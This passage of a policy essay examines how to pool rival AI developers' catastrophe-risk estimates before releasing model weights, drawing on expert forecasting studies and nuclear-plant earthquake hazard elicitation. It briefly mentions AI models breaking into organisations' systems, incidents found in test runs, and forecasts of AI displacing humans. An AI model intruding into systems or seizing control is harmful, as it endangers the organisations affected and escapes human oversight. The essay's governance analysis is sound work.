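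Both groups thought that AI would almost certainly outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were also close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected it in 2450. After eight weeks of discussion, the sceptics still started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group still started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

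Organisers chose these people for their strong disagreement, so typical experts might have changed their views more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had joined such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and the other 41% that it was complicated. Developers would also be discussing a particular model, which they can test, rather than risks over the rest of the century. The sceptics said that real-world demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and that was three years before developers' models broke into real organisations' systems.

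The two groups' failure to converge has one advantage for pooling. Because they held on to their views, their errors stayed almost as independent as they were before the discussion.

### The 2026 Delphi study

The largest recent exercise of this kind covered AI risks in general. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025. For each scenario, the experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Before the later rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the unsigned written reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of these experts, 214 finished.

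The experts' probabilities were averaged at the end. The average probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5% if organisations take no additional measures, and 12% if they take pragmatic ones. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. In the 2022 tournament the threshold was about 800 million deaths, which is one reason its estimates for 2030 were lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%.

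Saeri and colleagues do not show that views on catastrophe converged. They defined consensus on which groups are vulnerable and who is responsible as at least 90% of answers lying within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Experts reached it for 81% of the cases they rated extremely vulnerable but only 14% of those they rated moderately vulnerable. The researchers set no such threshold for the severity of harm, where the experts differed most over how likely catastrophe was. The main results give average probabilities but not how they changed between rounds. Saeri and colleagues conclude that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements.

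A stable average would not have been conclusive either. In later rounds, the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers, so someone tired of the questions could leave those answers unchanged and look firmly convinced. The feedback also included summaries written by a language model, next to the original comments. Experts who read only the summaries would have shared any mistakes in them.

Only nine of the experts worked for frontier AI companies, so the study provides little evidence on whether developers' estimates would move closer together. Its participants also had no private test results about a particular release to share.

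### What discussion adds and what it costs

Discussion can make developers' errors more correlated without making their combined estimate worse, although the formula for correlated errors suggests otherwise. Suppose four developers have equally good independent tests, and each sees all four results and averages them. Their estimates are now correlated, but the group's average is the same as it would have been without the exchange, because each developer has already done the averaging. Discussion does harm when it gives one developer's error more weight than it deserves.

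The table gives the chance of a wrong release in Example B if the group averages log odds and the developers have no shared bias.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Four equally accurate developers** | | |
| No discussion | 2.3% | 12% |
| Everyone moves halfway to the first speaker | 6.5% | 13% |
| Everyone adopts the first speaker's estimate | 16% | 16% |
| **One developer is twice as accurate** | | |
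| No discussion | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Discussion shows whose evidence is better, and everyone weights it correctly | 0.4% | 2.3% |

If developers' errors are independent, moving halfway toward the first speaker's estimate nearly triples the error rate. At a correlation of 0.6, it hardly matters, because the developers have little independence to lose. As with track records, the possible gain from finding the best developer is larger at that correlation. Discussion might identify that developer without dozens of seed questions, because rivals can sometimes recognise a better test from its description. But they might also be wrong about whose test is better, and then the group would be no better off than if it had followed the first speaker.

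### Open evidence, private estimates

A compromise close to IDEA would keep most of the gain from discussion. Developers would share their test results, question each other about them, and then each send the evaluator a final estimate without seeing anyone else's. IDEA shows the group everyone's first estimates before the discussion, but the evaluator could withhold these too and use them only to check how much each developer's estimate had changed.

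Submitting final estimates privately keeps developers from copying one another's numbers, but they can still be swayed by one another's arguments. A developer that says its model "obviously" can't help with a biological weapon has more or less revealed its estimate. Developers might therefore take turns presenting evidence, starting with the strongest evidence against release. Outside forecasters who didn't attend could also read a transcript and make their own estimates. If these differed sharply from the developers' estimates, the evaluator would have reason to suspect pressure during the discussion.

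The main weakness of discussion is that developers would leave things out. Their lawyers would probably warn them that a written record of a high risk estimate could be used against the company after an accident, and that rivals who agree not to release a product may face questions under competition law. Training methods and customer data are trade secrets, and an unfixed flaw may be too dangerous to describe to anyone.

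This kind of silence would hide alarming results more often than reassuring ones, because reassuring results are easier to share. Suppose four developers all start at 2% after reading the same papers, and each runs one independent test. Two tests are alarming and triple the odds of catastrophe, and two are reassuring and cut the odds to a third. All the evidence together leaves the risk at 2%, and averaging the developers' log odds gives the same figure if they never talk. If they do talk, but only the two reassuring results come up, the developers with reassuring results end at 0.23% and those with alarming results end at 0.68%. The average of their log odds is then 0.39%, about five times too low, and the group publishes.

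The evaluator could reduce this problem by having developers register each test before they run it, so that a missing result is at least visible. The group could give the evaluator the same right to disclose redactions that METR has. A developer could also report the factor by which a result changed its odds without describing the test. In the example, the evaluator would receive two factors of 3 and two of 1/3, which multiply to 1 and leave the estimate at 2%. With three alarming tests and one reassuring one, the same method gives 15.5%, while averaging the developers' log odds gives only 3.4%. The higher figure would be right only if the tests were independent, and the evaluator would need enough access to check that.

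## How were rival earthquake hazard estimates combined for nuclear sites?

Two teams studied the same earthquake hazard and got very different answers, which taught the nuclear industry how much the method of collecting expert estimates matters. In the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate earthquake hazard at the 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities fund, studied most of the same sites. The US Geological Survey had warned that an earthquake like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. Large earthquakes are so rare there that past records could not show whether this was true, so both teams turned to experts.

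Each team drew hazard curves, which show the chance per year that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. The experts disagreed about where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how shaking fades with distance, so each site had many curves. At each strength, the mean curve gives the average of their probabilities and the median curve gives the middle one.

A US National Research Council panel reports that the two teams ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's mean hazard estimates were consistently higher, and the differences could reach orders of magnitude. The medians were closer, although Livermore's was still well above EPRI's at two of the three sites the panel plotted.

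Livermore's mean was unstable. For Savannah River, a federal nuclear site in South Carolina, preliminary results from a new Livermore study cut the laboratory's own mean estimate by a factor of about eight for shaking above a fifth of the strength of gravity, according to the Department of Energy (DOE) report *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992). That factor compares two Livermore estimates, so it doesn't measure the gap between Livermore and EPRI.

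A regulator can use agreement on the ranking to decide which plants to inspect first, but not to decide whether any is safe enough. Two groups of developers could likewise agree on which of two models is riskier, while one group puts both above a 1% stop line and the other puts both below it.

### One expert's effect on the mean

One of Livermore's ground-motion experts, expert 5, used a model that predicted unusually strong shaking. According to the DOE working group, Livermore recognised in 1987 that this expert's input could dominate the top of the range, especially at rock sites. Two hazard analysts, Martin McCann and Robin McGuire, questioned how the expert had adapted western data to the East and how well the model fitted eastern recordings.

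Livermore's mean was generally above the 85th percentile of its curves. If the curves' values follow a normal distribution on a log scale, a mean at the 85th percentile is 8.6 times the median, and the top 15% of the curves account for 85% of the mean. One very high estimate can account for most of such a mean, as the 10% estimate does in Example A.

Expert 5 could therefore dominate Livermore's mean at some sites, but probably doesn't explain the whole gap with EPRI. In its 1987 comparison, Livermore also attributed the gap to two other differences. The teams had set different minimum sizes for the earthquakes they counted, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil.

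EPRI's estimates may also have been too low. Its analysts had picked just three ground-motion models after a workshop, which may have understated the uncertainty. McGuire thought some of its teams had underestimated how often earthquakes happen, compared with the historical record. The working group judged the two studies' medians the most stable results and wanted the spread around them taken into account. It decided against using either study's mean as the single hazard curve for a site.

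### How the teams asked their questions

The two teams shared some experts, and the experts' inputs generally overlapped. The teams' agreement on ranking is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the gap between their estimates is harder to attribute to a difference in expertise.

Livermore asked each ground-motion expert to assign weights to a set of models. By design, the experts had little contact with one another and the laboratory's staff tried not to influence them. EPRI grouped its earth scientists into teams that each gave a joint view of where earthquakes might start, and left the ground-motion models to its own analysts.

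Asking experts for abstract quantities can unintentionally raise the mean hazard estimate. Earthquake scientists describe a region with two numbers, *a* and *b*, where the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude *m* or more is 10^(*a* − *bm*). Suppose the record shows one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more per century, and an expert gives *a* as 2.5 or 3.5 and *b* as 0.9 or 1.1. Only two of the four combinations fit the record, and on average they imply one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every 9,000 years. If the analyst treats *a* and *b* as independent and averages all four combinations, the result is one every 2,200 years. The expert would never have accepted one of the added combinations, *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 0.9, because it implies an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every ten years.

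The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), advises showing experts what their answers imply before treating those answers as final. An evaluator could do the same for AI developers. A developer that puts the chance of a flaw at 20% and the chance of harm from a flaw at 30% may be surprised that these answers imply a 6% risk of harm.

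In the early 1990s Livermore changed its ground-motion questions. After a one-day workshop, its staff interviewed experts individually and asked how strong the shaking would be for earthquakes of particular sizes at particular distances. Experts could compare these answers with recordings, which they couldn't do with a weight on a model. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, published for the NRC, gives the revised figures. Livermore's researchers concluded that their way of eliciting the inputs had caused the gap, and the National Research Council's panel says that correcting for this reduced the gap to small factors.

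The gap shrank when the laboratory changed its method, which is fairly strong evidence that procedure mattered more than earth science. It isn't conclusive, since the experts had also had several more years to learn. Budnitz and colleagues too thought procedure mattered more, though they found no completely satisfactory explanation for all the differences.

### The committee's procedure

The sponsors first wanted the committee to reconcile the two studies, but the committee decided that a better procedure for future studies would be more useful than a judgment on which team was right. Budnitz and colleagues describe four levels of study.

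| Level | Who supplies the evidence | Who weighs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published work and the integrator's own experience | One integrator |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts researchers | One integrator |
| 3 | Researchers also meet and debate in workshops | One integrator |
| 4 | Researchers debate before a panel | Each panel member, with a facilitator who combines their views |

The integrator may be one person or a small team. A sponsor chooses the level based on how contested and important the issue is, how much money is available, and the concerns of regulators and the public. Different parts of one study can use different levels. In the committee's example, engineers assessing a bridge in Illinois might hold Level 3 workshops on signs of large prehistoric earthquakes and settle everything else at Level 1.

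The procedure gives experts distinct roles. A *proponent* argues for one model. A *resource expert* explains a data set or a method. An *evaluator* weighs all the models, including those of rivals, and an *integrator* combines the results into one distribution. The same person can play several roles, but not at the same time. In the ground-motion procedure, proponents first calculate shaking from their own models. The experts then act as evaluators and estimate the same shaking, using any mixture of models.

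The committee tried these methods in two workshops. Experts still disagreed about which single model they would use, but when they weighted the whole range of models, their weights were very similar. Developers might also agree more about how much credence each view of open-weight models deserves than about which view is right.

At Level 4, each evaluator gives their own view and an estimate of what the informed technical community would think. "Informed" means that everyone in the community has hypothetically seen the same data and heard the same debates as the panel. The facilitator aims to represent that community, including its disagreements. The experts can disagree about the science as long as they agree that the final distribution represents the range of views fairly.

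The facilitator also challenges answers that don't fit together. If an expert's range is much narrower than the spread of everyone's estimates, the facilitator asks whether the expert thinks the others are almost certainly wrong. In Example A, the facilitator would ask the developer at 0.1% this question about the developer at 10%. The facilitator takes responsibility for the combined result and defends it in public, while each expert remains responsible for their own answer. Peer reviewers follow the work from early on, so they can object while there is still time to change it.

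### Equal weights and outliers

The committee preferred to weight panel members equally, because that avoids naming the best expert. But it didn't think equal weights were automatically right. The experts should be equally credible, depend on one another's evidence to the same degree, and together represent the wider community. The facilitator creates these conditions by choosing the panel carefully and showing everyone the same data and models.

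Equal weights fail when one panel member holds a view that almost nobody else shares. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity could happen throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give that view 20%, but if only one expert in a hundred held it, a weight of 1% would be needed to represent the community. The committee would treat an expert as an outlier only if their view is far from everyone else's and they can't support it with solid data or reasoning. The expert also gets a chance to show that others agree.

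In Example A, averaging the probabilities stops the release if the most worried developer's view has at least about 5% of the weight. Under this approach, the question is therefore whether at least one informed specialist in twenty shares that view. An evaluator could find out by asking specialists outside the companies, which would be better than letting the other three developers decide.

The committee saw no point in reducing an expert's weight if doing so would barely change the result. Since an unusually low estimate barely changes a mean, facilitators following this advice would mostly discount high estimates. That was reasonable when a poorly supported model was inflating the hazard estimate, but AI developers would need to examine their lowest estimates just as carefully, especially if they average log odds.

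When numerical weights seem artificial, the committee allows the facilitator to set the combined distribution by judgment, after studying why the experts differ. This could produce a better answer than any formula, but it would also give the facilitator great power over an AI release.

### The Academies' review and the later guidance

The National Research Council panel liked the facilitator's role, the separation of proponents from evaluators, and the workshops. It thought the report's most important message was that choosing experts carefully and handling their discussions skilfully can improve a hazard study.

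The panel had reservations, though. It wasn't sure that experts can judge what the whole informed community thinks. It found some of the statistical methods more sophisticated than the data justified, and suggested that combining opinions by judgment may be at least as valid as using a formula. It had asked the committee to document what it had learned from earlier hazard studies, but the committee's report cited only the Livermore and EPRI studies. The full procedure was expensive, so the panel expected sponsors to use it only for major critical facilities.

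The panel's doubt about the "informed community" proved important. In 2012 the NRC issued practical guidance for Level 3 and 4 studies, which changed the aim from representing the community's views to representing the range of technically defensible interpretations. This makes it clearer that an interpretation shouldn't be included just because someone holds it. The NRC also treated Levels 3 and 4 as equally acceptable for regulation. It updated the guidance in 2018 to cover all four levels.

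The newer aim seems safer for combining AI developers' estimates. People who build frontier models may share an optimistic bias, and even a perfectly accurate summary of their beliefs would preserve it. But somebody must decide which interpretations are defensible, and rivals would dispute that decision as much as the choice of weights.

### From the median to the mean

The NRC had to set licensing rules while its two main sources still disagreed about the mean. Its 1997 guidance for new plants used the median, which was less sensitive to the choice of study and to one expert's extreme estimate. According to the NRC's *Issue 199*, the criterion was a median yearly chance of one in 100,000 that shaking would exceed the level at which a plant must still be able to shut down safely. The NRC took this figure from 29 existing plants in the central and eastern United States.

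Comparing new plants with existing ones partly avoided the dispute over absolute levels, but it also tied the limit to estimates that could change. Preliminary work by the US Geological Survey in 2004 put the figure for the same 29 sites at 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models. The NRC could have updated its criterion to match, but it would then have accepted about six times as much calculated hazard at new plants. Keeping the old criterion would have held new plants to a standard that many existing ones no longer met.

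A similar rule for AI, accepting any release no riskier than models already public, would be harder to justify than the NRC's. Regulators had reviewed the existing plants before licensing them, while each AI company decided for itself to publish. Each slightly riskier release would also raise the baseline for the next one.

In 2007 the NRC introduced an alternative approach that uses the mean hazard estimate and sets an absolute target for plant performance. To estimate how often earthquakes will damage a reactor, analysts multiply the chance of each strength of shaking by the chance that it damages the plant, and add up the results. The mean is the natural choice for this calculation because it gives the expected frequency of damage.

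When NRC staff checked existing plants for Issue 199, they calculated the damage frequency separately with three sets of mean hazard curves, from EPRI in 1989, Livermore in 1994 and the Geological Survey in 2008. This let reviewers see how much the result depended on the source. A group of developers could similarly report the pooled risk under each rival view of open weights next to the overall average.

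### How later studies fared

The study for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, was finished in 1998 and used panels of experts much as the committee recommended. Because the waste would stay dangerous for so long, the analysts had to consider shaking with a yearly chance of one in 100 million. At that probability, the mean estimate was more than ten times the acceleration of gravity, several times the strongest shaking instruments had then recorded. The experts had described the scatter in ground motion with bell curves that have no upper limit, so the estimates kept rising as the analysts considered rarer events.

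Geologists later pointed out that the mountain's rock, which is more than ten million years old, didn't show the damage that such shaking should have caused. DOE then used this evidence to lower the estimates. AI developers could instead underestimate the risk of catastrophe if they use a bell curve that gives too little chance to extreme outcomes.

Switzerland's PEGASOS project, a Level 4 study for the country's nuclear plants, finished in 2004 after about four years and found much higher hazards than earlier studies had. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen plant, argued that the procedure turned disagreement between experts into inflated uncertainty, which raised the mean. His employer had an interest in a lower figure, but his objection resembles the one critics had made to Livermore's mean. The operators then paid for a second project, which ran from 2008 to 2013, used better site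 data and found lower hazards. The Swiss regulator rejected that project's model of earthquake sources, replaced it with one from the national seismological service, and set the official hazard in 2016.

The American model of earthquake sources was accepted more easily. EPRI, DOE and the NRC, whose separate studies had started the dispute, sponsored it together. PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* says the project ran from April 2008 to December 2011 and followed the Level 3 procedure. According to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*, the model replaced those that industry and government had used since the late 1980s. The NRC asked plants to reassess their hazard with it. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC compared the new results with each plant's design to decide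 which plants needed a fuller risk study.

The committee wanted its results to stay stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. The 2012 source model has met that aim, since analysts still use it. Ground-motion estimates have changed more often, and NRC's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* shows that the agency was still issuing reassessments of individual sites in September 2025. The source model's stability doesn't prove that it is accurate, because no large earthquake has tested it and experts can share a mistake for decades.

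The committee thought some projects important enough to justify spending a million dollars or more, which is a small sum for a frontier AI developer. But four years is far too long for a decision about a model that will probably be outdated within a year. The committee's schedule for ground motion alone seems more practical, with several months of preparation, two workshops of two or three days each, and about a month for final estimates. Developers could hold workshops on the one or two claims that matter most, as in the bridge example, and use published evidence for the rest.

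### What AI developers could copy

Developers could adopt the committee's roles almost unchanged, as long as they don't fill all of them themselves.

| Role | In an earthquake study | For publishing a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent | A scientist who defends one model | The developer that wants to publish, and anyone with a case against |
| Resource expert | A geologist who has mapped a fault | Staff or contractors who ran the safety tests |
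| Evaluator | A scientist who weighs every model | Outside specialists, with some staff from rival developers |
| Integrator | The person or team that combines the estimates and defends the result | An independent evaluator |

Documentation and early peer review would also work for AI risk estimates. A reviewer who joins at the end of a release decision will be under pressure to approve it, because the launch date is already set. If each developer had to record which models, tests and assumptions it used, a reviewer could find problems like expert 5's model or the untested combinations of *a* and *b*.

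The biggest difference from AI developers is that the earthquake scientists could check their work against a record of past earthquakes. Even in the East, small earthquakes are common enough to measure, and a well-tested formula links their frequency to that of larger ones. McGuire could use the record to challenge some of EPRI's teams. AI developers can count minor incidents, such as the three cases Anthropic found in its test runs, but there is no known formula for estimating the chance of a catastrophe from that count.

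Regulators also had legal power over the earthquake studies. The NRC could require plants to reassess their hazard, and the Swiss regulator could replace part of a study it didn't accept. A group of AI companies would have to give an evaluator that authority by contract, and a company that disliked a result could leave. New estimates were also useful after a plant had opened, because its owner could still strengthen it or shut it down, which a developer can't do with a model once it has published the weights.

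Finally, most of the earthquake experts had no plant to license. The committee expected a good proponent to accept that a favourite hypothesis might prove wrong, and advised dropping any panel member who couldn't act as an impartial evaluator. Applied strictly, that rule might remove every member of a panel of rival AI companies. The utilities had a commercial interest in the earthquake estimates too, and the study they paid for gave the lower figures. That is a good reason to have people without a commercial stake make the final estimates, although it doesn't prove bias, since Livermore's mean had serious faults of its own.

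Developers could also commission two panels for the same release, with different members and facilitators, and keep them apart until both have reported. The committee judged its own procedure partly by whether separate groups using it would get comparable results. Livermore might not have discovered how much its questions had affected its answers without a second study of the same sites. If two panels put the risk of a release at 0.2% and 2%, the developers would learn before publishing that the method of pooling was a large source of uncertainty.
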